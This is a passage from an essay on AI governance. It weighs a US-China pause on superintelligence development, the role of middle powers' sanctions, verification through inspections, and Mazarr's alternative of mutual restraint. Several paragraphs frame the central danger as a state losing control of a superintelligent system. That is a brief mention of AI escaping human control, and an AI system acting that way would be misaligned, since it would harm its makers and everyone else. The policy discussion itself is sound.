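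Xi has taken the more cooperative public position. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may mean it, but a country that is behind also gains when the leading country slows down. A willingness to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be better evidence of his sincerity than a speech.

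These steps fall well short of a pause, though an incident channel could make one easier by giving each side practice in sharing bad news. They also matter to middle powers, because a country that had joined one superpower in the hope of a decisive victory would have less to gain from its loyalty if the superpowers started to bargain seriously.

### Would restraint just hand over the lead?

Opponents of a pause argue that only careful countries would stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes this line and answers it.

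The essay's answer is that losing control of a superintelligence would harm its maker as well as everyone else, so the leading country would only be the first to face the danger. But a country that stops alone is still at risk, because its rival could lose control of its own system. In Roussel and colleagues' own model of two evenly matched states, a catastrophe must be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before one state should pause while the other races. The objection is therefore fairly strong against stopping alone and much weaker against a pause that binds both sides. A binding pause needs verification, which the model leaves out.

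Middle powers have no lead to lose, but their sanctions could change who is ahead. American developers depend heavily on Dutch, South Korean and Japanese suppliers, while export controls have already cut China off from the most advanced chipmaking equipment and pushed it to build its own. The same sanctions on both countries might therefore hurt America more, and Washington would reasonably see this as helping China. The coalition could respond by withholding other goods that China needs, or by offering America relief as soon as both superpowers accepted inspections.

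In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, the strategist Michael Mazarr doubts that anyone can gain the kind of lead at stake in the objection. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He proposes that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks. America would keep investing to avoid falling far behind.

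This would require much less of governments than a moratorium, and it would leave the pace of development largely unchanged. It would reduce bandwagoning mainly by persuading countries that there will be no decisive winner to join. Mazarr also wants America to show restraint in using its new capabilities, so that others don't fear subjugation. He admits that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that either side could act rashly if it came to expect a sudden breakthrough. He thought neither superpower expected one when he wrote, but that was before the forecasts of November 2026.
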